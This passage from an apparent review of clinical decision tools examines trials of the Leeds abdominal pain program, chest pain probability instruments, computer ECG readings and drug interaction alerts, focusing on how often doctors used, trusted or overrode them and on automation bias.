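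The same pattern held more generally. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool on new patients at the hospital that had developed it as when they tested it elsewhere. It was about three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool as when others did. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the cause. Developers may have judged their own work generously, or the patients and the doctors' ways of recording findings may have suited the program better at the hospital where it was developed. The Leeds program assumed that findings are independent wherever it was used, so that assumption cannot explain the difference by itself.

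### The randomised trial

Liu and colleagues screened more than 25,000 titles and abstracts and found only one trial that met their standards for measuring effects on patients. In that trial, published in 1992, Wellwood and colleagues assigned 40 junior doctors to four groups. The doctors saw 5,193 patients with suspected appendicitis. Wellwood, a surgeon at Whipps Cross, also co-wrote the review and the 1986 study.

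| Doctors' group | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis recognised by first doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,610 | 42.8% | 29 of 102 (28%) |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 39 of 92 (42%) |
| Forms and Leeds program | 986 | 38.5% | 35 of 73 (48%) |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 26 of 57 (46%) |

Admissions differed significantly between the groups (p < 0.001), but the rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations did not. Doctors in all four groups correctly ruled out appendicitis in 96–98% of the patients who did not have it, but at first missed more than half of the cases. The review gives inconsistent p-values for the difference between the groups in recognising appendicitis (0.07 in one place and 0.035 in another), and its abstract treats the difference as not significant.

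The trial may also be less independent of the 1986 study than the review suggests, because the two publications almost certainly describe the same patients. For Whipps Cross, Adams and colleagues reported 689 admissions among 1,611 patients in the baseline period and 1,332 among 3,583 in the test period. In the trial, the group without a tool had 689 admissions among 1,610 patients, and the other three groups together had 1,332 among 3,583.

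If so, the "no tool" group consists of patients seen before the system arrived. Liu and colleagues classify the design as simultaneous or overlapping, but in the 1986 paper the baseline comes first. The fall from 42.8% would then be a before-and-after difference, and other changes over the same period could have contributed to it. Only the comparisons among the three groups with forms could be based on random assignment.

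Among those three groups, adding the program to the forms made no visible difference to admissions. Adding feedback lowered the rate by a further four percentage points, but this difference is barely significant (p = 0.046) even if every patient is counted as independent. Only eight doctors received the feedback, so a few cautious or confident ones could have shifted the result.

Offering the program added little in this trial, but that is weak evidence against the advice itself, because doctors often made their decision before they had it. In the group with forms and the program, doctors used the computer for 50% of eligible patients, and the output was ready before their diagnosis in only 39%. The margin of error for the comparison with forms alone is about four percentage points either way, so the program could have reduced admissions by as much as 3.5 points across the group. If that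 reduction came entirely from the 39% of patients whose doctors had the output in time, admissions among those patients would have fallen by nine points.

The review found one other comparison of doctors with and without a tool, a before-and-after study by Ohmann and colleagues. It tested a score for appendicitis, not a Bayesian program. Doctors using the score recognised 95.5% of patients with appendicitis, compared with 91.5% before, a difference that could be due to chance. But they correctly ruled out appendicitis in only 78.1% of the other patients, compared with 86.4% before (p < 0.001).

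When calculated for patients instead of advice, *d*′ is about 2.5 both with and without the score. The doctors became more willing to diagnose appendicitis but no better at telling who had it. The study had no control group, so it can't prove that the score caused this change. Counting only the additional cases the doctors found would have made the score look helpful.

Hospitals have since built similar tools into electronic records, so doctors don't have to go to a separate machine. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support on Diagnostic Imaging for Pediatric Appendicitis* (Kharbanda, Vazquez-Benitez and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of one such tool at 17 emergency departments with 5,940 children and adolescents. The tool did not reduce the overall use of CT or ultrasound scans, but in one health system it was associated with fewer scans among patients at low or moderate risk.

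### How often doctors used the programs

Even during the eight-hospital study, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the 7,757 cases where the design called for a computer analysis. Research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Yet when Adams and colleagues polled 100 users afterwards, about 94% of those who answered thought the system should be more widely available, though three in ten said it took too much time when they were busy.

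Clifford and colleagues found that doctors at one participating hospital used the program for 64% of patients in the early phase, when interest was high, and for 10% later. At Whipps Cross, doctors said they had skipped it because they were overworked or the case was too easy. Filling in the form took them three minutes on average, and using the computer took five.

Hospitals outside the trials also soon stopped using the system. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two still used it in routine care after 12 months. The main reasons it gives are that consultants did not support the system, junior doctors had a negative attitude, and there was too little clerical help. The interviewees included chief executives, responsible consultants and clerical staff, so the finding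 about junior doctors may partly reflect other people's views of them. The shortage of clerical help is consistent with the 1986 study, in which paid assistants did much of the work.

Harvey and colleagues first offered another Bayesian program for abdominal pain to emergency physicians in 1982, through a terminal connected to a distant mainframe by telephone. Physicians used it for 15% of eligible patients. In 1991 the researchers moved it to a personal computer and made it easier to use, which cut consultation time from six minutes to two. Use rose to 44%. Liu and colleagues, who describe both studies, caution that different doctors took part in each, so the redesign may not explain the whole increase.

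The physicians who used the 1991 version were also more likely to call the program reliable. Liu and colleagues mention changes to the machine and its ease of use, but none to the program's reasoning. The program may have seemed more dependable because it was faster, or the second group of physicians may have been more used to computers. Reliability ratings can therefore rise without any improvement in the advice.

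As far as these accounts show, doctors could inspect the same amount of the Leeds program whether they used it for 10% of patients or 64%. The districts that kept it and those that dropped it had the same system. Its visible probabilities did not make up for the time doctors lost using it or for a consultant's lack of interest.

Doctors might have used an opaque program even less. Liu and colleagues thought that doctors probably feel more comfortable with a simple, transparent method than with a neural network. But the six studies of use they found covered only two programs, both Bayesian. No hospital offered some doctors the Leeds program with its probabilities and others a version that gave only a diagnosis, so the trials cannot show what difference inspectability made.

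### Right and wrong output

Adams and colleagues considered the danger that doctors would fall "under the spell" of the computer and stop making their own decisions. They believed this had not happened, because the few doctors hostile to the system had ignored it and the rest appeared to have used it responsibly. To test that impression, they would have had to examine what doctors did when the program was wrong.

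In the study, the program's leading diagnosis was right in 3,911 cases and wrong in 1,828. That was enough wrong advice for the researchers to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often doctors followed it. They reported the accuracy of the program and of the doctors, but not how often the doctors agreed with the program when it was right and when it was wrong. They also reported that 37% of wrong first diagnoses were later corrected, up from 27% in the baseline period, but those corrections came from consultation, tests and review by the surgical team.

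Separate totals for the doctors and the program do very little to answer the question. The review's tables give these figures for the two groups at Whipps Cross that had the program.

| | Program indicated appendicitis | First doctor diagnosed appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 patients with appendicitis | 82 | 61 |
| 1,855 patients without appendicitis | 98 | 64 |

The doctors could have agreed with anywhere from 16% to 74% of the program's 82 correct warnings, because their own 61 correct diagnoses could have overlapped with those warnings in as few as 13 patients or as many as 61. They could have agreed with anywhere from none to 65% of its 98 false alarms. The table is therefore consistent both with doctors who were excellent at spotting the program's mistakes and with doctors who could not spot them at all.

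The totals imply that the program recognised appendicitis in at least 21 patients in whom the first doctor missed it, and that it raised at least 34 false alarms that the doctors avoided. In most cases the doctor made the diagnosis before the program's output was ready, so neither figure measures how often doctors considered its advice and rejected it.

Neither the 1986 results nor the data that Liu and colleagues extracted from the other trials distinguish how doctors responded when the program was right from how they responded when it was wrong. Researchers therefore did not measure appropriate reliance in two decades of hospital research on a program whose designers wanted doctors to feel free to disregard it. Measuring it would not have required a new trial, because the forms already asked for the doctor's diagnosis. A second entry after the doctor had read the printout would have shown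 who changed their mind, in which direction, and whether the program had been right.

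## Trials of probability estimates for chest pain

The Leeds program needed a computer to combine 36 items of information. In the 1980s, American researchers built tools for chest pain that needed far fewer items and that a doctor could work through on a single card. If doctors had neglected the Leeds program because its reasoning was hard to check, they should have been more willing to use these tools.

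Chest pain may be a sign of acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina. Missing a case can be fatal, so doctors admit many patients as a precaution, often to a coronary care unit with intensive monitoring. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, notes that more than half of the patients admitted to American hospitals with chest pain turn out not to have ischaemia.

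### How the tools produce a probability

The Goldman protocol is a flow chart. Goldman, Jarret and colleagues built the first version from the records of 482 patients (*A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, 1982). They used recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients into groups by the finding that best separates those with infarctions from the rest. Goldman, Cook and colleagues built a later version from data on 1,379 patients and tested it on another 4,770 (*A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*, 1988).

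The online summary *Protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* sets out the chart's questions, which begin with the patient's ECG. If the ECG shows certain new changes in two or more leads, the patient belongs to a group in which 75% had an infarction. Otherwise the doctor answers questions about when the pain began, whether the patient has had heart disease before and where the pain spreads.

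Suppose a 55-year-old with no history of heart disease has had pain in the chest and left arm since this morning. The ECG shows no new changes, pressing on the chest doesn't reproduce the pain, and the pain doesn't spread to the back, abdomen or legs. The last question on the chart is whether the pain is stabbing. If it is, the patient is in a group with a 2% rate of infarction, and the chart's advice is not to admit to the coronary care unit. If it isn't, the rate is 17% and the advice is to admit.

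A doctor can see which answer led to the chart's recommendation, and can also check whether its recommendations are consistent. The chart recommends coronary care when the probability of infarction is at least 7%, but advises against it for a group with an infarction rate of 8%. The percentages are based on both the patients used to build the chart and those used to test it, which may explain the inconsistency.

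In the 1988 test, the protocol would have sent 88.0% of patients with infarctions to coronary care, compared with 87.8% for the doctors. It would have kept out 74% of patients without infarctions, compared with 71% for the doctors. Goldman and his colleagues said that only further study could show whether doctors would do better with the protocol's help.

The acute ischaemic heart disease predictive instrument adds weights, as GLADYS did, for seven yes-or-no findings, four from the patient's history and symptoms and three from the ECG. The developers estimated the weights together by logistic regression, which limits double counting. A printed chart gives the probability for every combination of findings, from 4% to 90%. These are some of the probabilities for patients whose main complaint is chest pain.

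| Patient's history | No ECG changes | Abnormal T waves only | Abnormal T waves and a raised or lowered ST segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infarction, no nitroglycerin | 19% | 42% | 78% |
| Infarction or nitroglycerin | 27% | 53% | 85% |
| Both | 37% | 65% | 90% |

Nitroglycerin is a drug that relieves angina, and the T wave and ST segment are parts of the ECG tracing. Abnormal T waves roughly triple the odds in every row. A doctor who thinks a T wave has looked abnormal for years can instead read the probability one column to the left.

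### From the calculator to the ECG machine

In 1984, Pozen and colleagues published a trial of the instrument at several hospitals. A research assistant worked out the probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the emergency doctor, who was free to ignore it. According to *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary* (1988), coronary care admissions fell by 30% among patients without ischaemia. An emergency doctor objected in a letter, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), that the rate of false negative diagnoses was 3.3% with the instrument and 2.5% without it. A reliable comparison of rates this low requires a large number of patients.

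The 1988 study investigated how the instrument's estimate might have changed decisions by asking 86 physicians to estimate the probability of ischaemia in three cases. For the low-risk case, the physicians' average was 46% and the instrument's estimate was 19%. For the other two, they nearly agreed. Physicians considered keeping a patient out of coronary care only when their own estimate was roughly 10–30%, so lowering an estimate from 46% to 19% could change the decision. The study supports this explanation only indirectly, since it did not record how physicians responded to the instrument's estimate.

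In *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, Corey and Merenstein (1987) had doctors at a community hospital in Pittsburgh calculate the probability themselves. The doctor marked the findings on a worksheet and read the probability from a table, which took 30 to 60 seconds. During a randomised phase, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. The researchers then dropped the consent forms, left the worksheets in a dispenser and visited once a week. Doctors used the worksheet for two of the next 71 eligible patients.

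Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. All six said it told them nothing they didn't already know, and none wanted to continue with it. Only one said the calculation took too long. Some doctors had also noticed that a patient with an old right bundle branch block, a defect in how electrical signals travel through the heart, could get the same probability as a patient whose ECG showed an obvious infarction. These doctors lost confidence in the instrument for later patients too. They were right to reject that result, but by abandoning the instrument they also gave up its correct estimates.

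Researchers at a university hospital attached a prediction rule to the back of emergency department forms. In results published in 1994, 68 physicians reported looking at the rule for 115 of 252 patients and changing one decision because of it. More experienced physicians used it less. The most common reasons for disregarding the rule were confidence in their own judgement and lack of time.

The instrument's developers built a revised version, ACI-TIPI, into ECG machines so that clinicians no longer had to calculate the probability themselves. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (Selker et al., 1998) reports a trial of 10,689 patients at ten emergency departments, with the probability either printed on the ECG or left off.

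The clearest change was among patients seen by unsupervised residents. With the probability printed, these residents sent home 56% of patients instead of 45%, and admitted 10% to coronary care instead of 14%. In hospitals with large coronary care units, the share of patients without ischaemia who went to the unit fell from 15% to 12%, but the overall change in where these patients went could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Doctors still sent 96% of patients with infarctions or unstable angina to a monitored bed. The trial gives some evidence that doctors avoided unnecessary admissions without missing more of the serious cases, which the Leeds trials could not establish. Its main weakness is that the strongest results come from subgroups, where chance differences are easier to find.

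### Printed probabilities that changed little

*Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial that switched ACI-TIPI on and off in alternate months at rural hospitals in Colorado. Among 1,861 patients, the probability estimate made no significant difference to diagnosis or to where doctors sent them. Doctors sent home 51.2% of patients without ischaemia when the estimate was available and 53.2% when it wasn't.

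This result doesn't contradict the earlier trial. Westfall and colleagues could reliably detect a change of about 7.5 percentage points among patients without ischaemia, but the changes in the 1998 trial's hospitals with large coronary care units were only three points. The new machines also printed the probability on a separate copy of the ECG, which the doctor several times never saw.

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors at an urban teaching hospital risk estimates and recommendations in the emergency department and again each morning before ward rounds. They used only flowsheets and stickers, with no personal contact. Over six cycles, they alternated five weeks of providing this information with five weeks without it, separated by two-week breaks.

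Among 1,921 patients, doctors admitted 52% when they had the information and 51% when they did not. The coronary care admission rate was 10% and the average stay was 4.9 days in both periods. This hospital may have had few unnecessary coronary care admissions left to avoid. Even so, the information made no detectable difference for low-risk patients, the group it was most likely to help.

None of these trials compared a probability alone with the same probability with the reasoning behind it. Their results vary more clearly with how much work the tool required and who used it than with how transparent it was. An opaque tool, the neural network for chest pain tested in *Effects of neural network feedback to physicians on admit/discharge decision* (Sease, Shofer and colleagues, 2004), fared no better. It changed the doctor's management in only two cases, probably because its output arrived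 after the doctor had decided.

### When the doctor already agrees

A printed probability might affect care even when it does not correct an inflated estimate. In *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients* (Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2009), clinicians estimated each patient's probability of acute coronary syndrome (infarction or unstable angina) before randomisation. Their estimates averaged 4%, the same as the computer's. In the intervention group, the clinician and the patient then received a printout with the computer's figure and a graph.

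| Result | No printout (185 patients) | Printout (184 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest scan with a substantial radiation dose and a negative result | 20% | 9% |
| Admitted without a significant cardiovascular diagnosis | 11% | 5% |
| Readmitted within seven days | 11% | 4% |
| Patient "very satisfied" with the explanation | 38% | 49% |
| Delayed or missed diagnosis | 1 patient | 0 patients |

The difference in admissions narrowly missed statistical significance, but the differences in scans and readmissions were significant. Clinicians did not overestimate the risk on average, so the printout can't have worked mainly by lowering their estimates, although it may have corrected some individual ones. It may have supported a decision clinicians already favoured, or reassured patients who would otherwise have wanted more tests. Either effect could also occur when the computer's estimate was too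 low.

*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes an unusually simple way to estimate the probability of acute coronary syndrome. The computer searches a database of 14,796 emergency patients for those who match the new patient on eight findings, and counts how many had the syndrome. A doctor can understand this calculation without knowing statistics, but the estimate would be unreliable if few patients matched.

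The same line of research led to a larger trial at four hospitals, *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability* (2014). Clinicians in one group received suggested actions and the probabilities of acute coronary syndrome and of a blood clot in the lung. In that group, 25% of patients had no serious diagnosis but received a substantial dose of radiation to the chest, compared with 33% in the control group (p = 0.038). The control group received neither the probabilities nor the suggestions, so the trial cannot show which made the difference.

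### A tool that may have taught its users

Doctors may learn from a tool and apply the lesson without consulting it again, an effect that counting consultations would miss. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, encountered this possibility when their trial failed. They studied residents at a 100-bed rural hospital who chose between coronary care and an ordinary bed with heart monitoring. In November 1987, Green told a department conference that the residents were overusing coronary care, and described the predictive instrument. The following July, the researchers began handing out pocket cards with its probability chart every other week and withdrawing them in the weeks between.

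| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care | Infarctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988, after the conference | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, cards in alternate weeks | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989, no cards | 45 | 64% | 18% |

The cards made no visible difference. Residents sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with cards and 53% in weeks without. With only 89 patients, however, the true effect could have been anything from cutting the odds of coronary care by almost two thirds to tripling them. The large fall had come before anyone received a card. From then on, the residents' decisions were about as accurate as the instrument at its best.

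Green and Mehr suggest that the residents had learned which findings mattered. The developers had chosen the instrument's seven findings from 57 candidates, and doctors often pay attention to others that are weak evidence of heart trouble. After their time on the service, the residents could not recall the chart's probabilities, but they could name the findings even several months later.

Once a doctor knows which findings matter, even a crude rule may be enough. Green and Mehr tested two such rules on their patients. One assigned patients to coronary care if they had more than two of the seven findings. The other did so if the ST segment had changed, or if chest pain was the main complaint and the patient had any one other finding. Both did as well as the full formula. *The power of simplicity*, a later article on simple rules, says that physicians disliked the instrument and that Green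 and Mehr replaced it with a three-question tree, but their 1997 article reports no such replacement.

If Green and Mehr are right, doctors may rarely use a card because they have absorbed its contents, rather than because they distrust it. The Pittsburgh doctors' complaint that it told them nothing new might even be a sign that the card had worked. But overconfident doctors would say the same, so researchers also have to check whether doctors' unaided decisions match the tool's. The idea would also help explain why forms alone improved diagnosis in the abdominal pain studies, since the forms listed the findings that the Leeds program used.

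### Other explanations for the change

Green and Mehr thought it unlikely that the residents had improved because researchers were watching them, since the change came before the trial and lasted after it. From the end of 1987, however, speakers at department conferences often questioned coronary care admissions. There were no penalties, but a resident might still have become more careful in order to avoid criticism. Hagen argued in his editorial that small meetings and informal feedback over many months were a fairly powerful intervention. In Leeds, the surgeons' improvement had faded after the trial and its feedback ended.

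The change may also have started earlier. Green and Mehr had no data from October 1985 to December 1987, so admissions to coronary care could have fallen at any time in the two years before the conference. New residents had arrived during that gap. However, patients' risk scores hadn't changed, the hospital had no new policy, and its private physicians still sent patients to coronary care at about the old rate. The comparison with private physicians is evidence against a general change at the hospital, but not against one confined to the residents.

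The results also don't show that the residents became better at distinguishing patients with infarctions from those without. They sent at least 73 of the 84 patients without an infarction to coronary care in 1984–85, and fewer than half of 74 during the trial year. This reduction wasn't random, since random cuts would have put about eight of the 15 patients with infarctions in coronary care at admission, and the residents put 13 there. But the residents may always have known which patients were at low risk and sent them to coronary care anyway because the hospital encouraged it. In that case, the conference changed their willingness to use coronary care (*c*), not their ability to discriminate (*d*′).

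The interviews are inconclusive because those residents had carried the cards during the trial and could have remembered the seven findings from them rather than from the conference. In a better test, researchers would tell one group of doctors only that they overuse coronary care, tell a second group the same thing and also show them the findings, and then compare the decisions both groups later make without the tool.

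*Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) provides limited evidence on whether training alone could explain the effect of a decision rule. A large public hospital made a chest pain rule its standard of care after three months of pilot testing and training. Among patients who had no major complications, the share that doctors sent to less intensive beds rose from 21% to 36%. After the change, the share was 38% when doctors used the rule and 27% when they didn't. This gap suggests that training alone doesn't explain the rise, unless doctors skipped the rule for patients who seemed riskier. The small rise from 21% to 27% is consistent with some learning but could also be chance.

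### Scores in current practice

Many guidelines now include chest pain scores, but doctors still underuse and often miscalculate them, according to *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of the GRACE risk score in 3,050 patients with a type of acute coronary syndrome. Using the score did not bring their care closer to the guidelines.

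*Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART) Scores* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors went against a score they had filled in themselves. HEART gives zero to two points for each of the five items in its name. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Patients with a total below four count as low risk, and doctors can often send them home.

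At six emergency departments, doctors admitted 2,101 (6.3%) of the 33,392 patients whom the score classed as low-risk. Within 30 days, 120 of these patients had died, had an infarction or undergone a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Doctors had admitted 40 of the 120 (33%), compared with 6% of the patients who had none of these events. They therefore tended to overrule the score when there was more reason to, but they still sent home two thirds of the patients who went on to have an event.

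Admission itself may explain some of this difference, because hospital tests can lead to procedures that a patient at home would not have had. If only deaths and infarctions count, doctors had admitted 11 of the 42 patients with these outcomes (26%). The researchers may also have missed events among patients who went home and later sought care elsewhere.

The doctors' decisions often followed individual items in the score. They admitted 19 of the 21 patients who had a low total but the maximum two points for troponin. A doctor who saw only the total could not have noticed the troponin points. However, the study was observational and every patient had a score, so it cannot show whether filling in the items improved decisions or whether doctors would have admitted the same patients on the troponin result alone.

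## Over-reliance and ignored warnings in routine care

Doctors could choose not to use a pocket card or worksheet, but two other rule-based technologies, both now routine in medical work, present their results automatically. ECG machines print a computer's reading above the tracing, and prescribing software displays a warning when a new drug may interact with another drug or trigger a recorded allergy. Doctors sometimes accept ECG readings that are wrong, and they dismiss most drug warnings, including some important ones.

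### How a machine reads an electrocardiogram

Computers have interpreted ECGs since 1961, and automated reports became standard in the late 1970s, according to *Natural language processing to classify electrocardiograms in patients with syncope*. One early program applied a decision tree to the height and duration of the waves, and a second generation added statistical methods. New equipment still follows the same basic procedure. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* (2026) describes software that first rejects recordings that are too noisy or have poor electrode contact. It then measures features such as the heart rate, the intervals between waves and the height of the ST segment, applies its rules to them, and produces a preliminary report.

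Some of the rules are simple. The PR interval is the time an electrical signal takes to pass from the upper chambers of the heart to the lower ones. If it exceeds 200 milliseconds, a typical program reports first-degree heart block. A doctor can check this diagnosis by measuring the interval on the tracing. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* uses this example to contrast rule-based programs with deep learning, which develops its own criteria from thousands of ECGs.

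A diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, is harder to check. The heartbeat becomes irregular, and the small P wave that normally comes before each beat disappears. A program therefore has to classify tiny bumps in the tracing as P waves or noise. The printout usually shows the tracing, a few measurements and the diagnosis, but not which bumps the program counted as P waves, so the doctor has to reconstruct the steps in between.

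Reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) takes practice. *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* notes that American cardiology societies call for 500 supervised readings during training and 100 a year afterwards to stay competent. Programs that interpret ECGs leave out things a doctor would consider. According to Emergency Medicine Cases, an educational website for emergency doctors, the programs can't compare a tracing with the patient's earlier ones and don't take the patient into account.

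### Experiments with right and wrong readings

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports an experiment in which 30 physicians interpreted ECGs with and without a computer's reading. Some of the readings were wrong, so the experiment could measure how wrong advice affected the physicians' interpretations, which the INSITE study could not.

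| Findings interpreted correctly | Without the reading | With the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Right readings helped (p < 0.0001). The loss from wrong readings could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but accuracy alone understates their influence. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which includes a systematic review, gives the counts behind the bottom row as 93 errors in 180 findings with the wrong reading and 78 in 180 without it. Tsai and colleagues reported that physicians agreed with the computer's mistake 67.7% of the time when they saw it and 34.6% when they did not. These percentages are consistent with 63 of the 93 errors and 27 of the 78. If so, physicians made the computer's mistakes more than twice as often when they could see them, while their other mistakes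 fell from 51 to 30. A wrong reading often replaced a different wrong answer, which changed the diagnosis without lowering the score.

Correct readings add 15 percentage points to accuracy and wrong ones subtract about eight, so on these figures a reading raises average accuracy if it is right for more than about 36% of findings. Any program in clinical use should easily exceed that. But the average gain does not protect a patient whose reading is wrong, and the physicians were poor at recognising such cases.

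An earlier experiment, by Hillson and colleagues in 1995, had a similar result. All participants read the same ten written cases with ECGs, but only half the participants also received the computer's reports. For the ECGs with incorrect reports, 55 of 63 answers (87%) were wrong among participants who received the reports, compared with 40 of 57 (70%) among those who did not.

A wrong computer reading can also affect treatment without changing the doctor's interpretation. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed a single ECG to 105 residents, 56 of whom also saw a wrong computer reading. The reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.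 Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. The matching computer reading seems to have made these residents more willing to act on a diagnosis they had already reached. This effect would not have shown up in a study that recorded only diagnoses, although a result from one ECG may not hold for others.

### Wrong readings that reached patients

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a 2019 study, examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. The machine was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

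The researchers inferred the doctors' conclusions from patients' records, and the same program interpreted all the ECGs. The study started from positive readings, so it can't show how often doctors rejected a correct reading, or how often the machine and the doctor both missed the condition. An older study summarised in *Black Box Warning* found that doctors accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

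These figures are hard to reconcile with the accounts of British clinicians who called the readings inaccurate and had learned to ignore them. The two groups may be different kinds of doctors. Family doctors read fewer ECGs than hospital specialists do, so they have less experience with which to judge the machine's reading. A reading can also unsettle a clinician who distrusts it. One told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues about an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, and said "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI".

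### How often doctors give up a right answer

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Goddard screened 13,821 papers on the subject and found 74 relevant studies, 30 of them in healthcare. Only four were similar enough to combine: the three ECG experiments and one in which nurses checked drug orders for errors. Wrong computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Doctors who would otherwise make 50 errors in a set of difficult cases would make about 63 with wrong advice.

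The interval is probably too narrow. The analysis lists 210 observations from the 105 residents in the single-ECG study, apparently because it counted each resident's diagnosis and recommendation separately. It also treats the 360 findings from Tsai and colleagues' 30 physicians as independent. Neither problem changes the direction of the result, since all four studies found more errors when the system's output was wrong.

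A more direct measure is how often someone has the right answer, consults a system and changes to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that recorded this, including the large ILIAD and QMR experiment and the later QMR study of 70 residents. It happened in 6% to 11% of all cases.

Those percentages look small partly because they include cases in which the doctor's first answer was already wrong. In the ILIAD and QMR experiment, doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis in 6% of all cases, which was 15% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly at the start. In a 2005 study by Westbrook and colleagues, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before they searched an information system and 50% afterwards. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of those they had first answered correctly. None of the four studies had a control group for these changes,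 and two of them tested tools for looking up information, which do not recommend a particular answer. The range therefore roughly indicates how often people abandon a right answer after consulting a computer, whether or not the computer caused the change.

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong automated advice, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, medical students were the most easily misled, and only doctors with at least 11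 years of experience showed no automation bias by the study's measure.

### Drug alerts

A drug interaction alert follows about the simplest kind of rule. If a patient takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, and the doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software displays a warning that the combination can cause bleeding. An allergy alert compares the new drug with the allergies on the patient's record. The doctor sees the conditions and the conclusion together on the screen and doesn't have to trace a chain of rules, as in MYCIN. The alert generally doesn't give the probability that this patient will be harmed.

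Doctors override most drug interaction alerts, dismissing the warning and keeping the order. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%. Individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

An override can be the right decision, for example when the patient has taken the two interacting drugs together for years or the doctor plans extra blood tests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors judged whether the overrides were justified. The ranges below come from the individual studies and differ slightly from those in the review's abstract.

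| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug or therapy | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose in kidney disease | 74–97% | 12–88% |

The allergy figures suggest that doctors are mostly right to ignore these alerts, and that the rules or the allergy records behind them are faulty. A patient's record may list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken without a reaction.

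For drug interaction alerts, judgements about whether overrides were appropriate vary so much that no single figure is informative. Two of the studies covered outpatient care in the same three years, and both found that doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers considered 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the difference between studies probably comes from each team's own criteria or the overrides it sampled. Many teams accepted "will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors gave, as a good reason for an override. Whether such an override is safe depends on whether anyone then does the monitoring. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread in newer work, where the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%.

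*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study behind the 68%, covered 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They judged 158 inappropriate, and the main dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure (28.5%), serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to certain drugs, 21.5%) and damage to the heart (16.5%).

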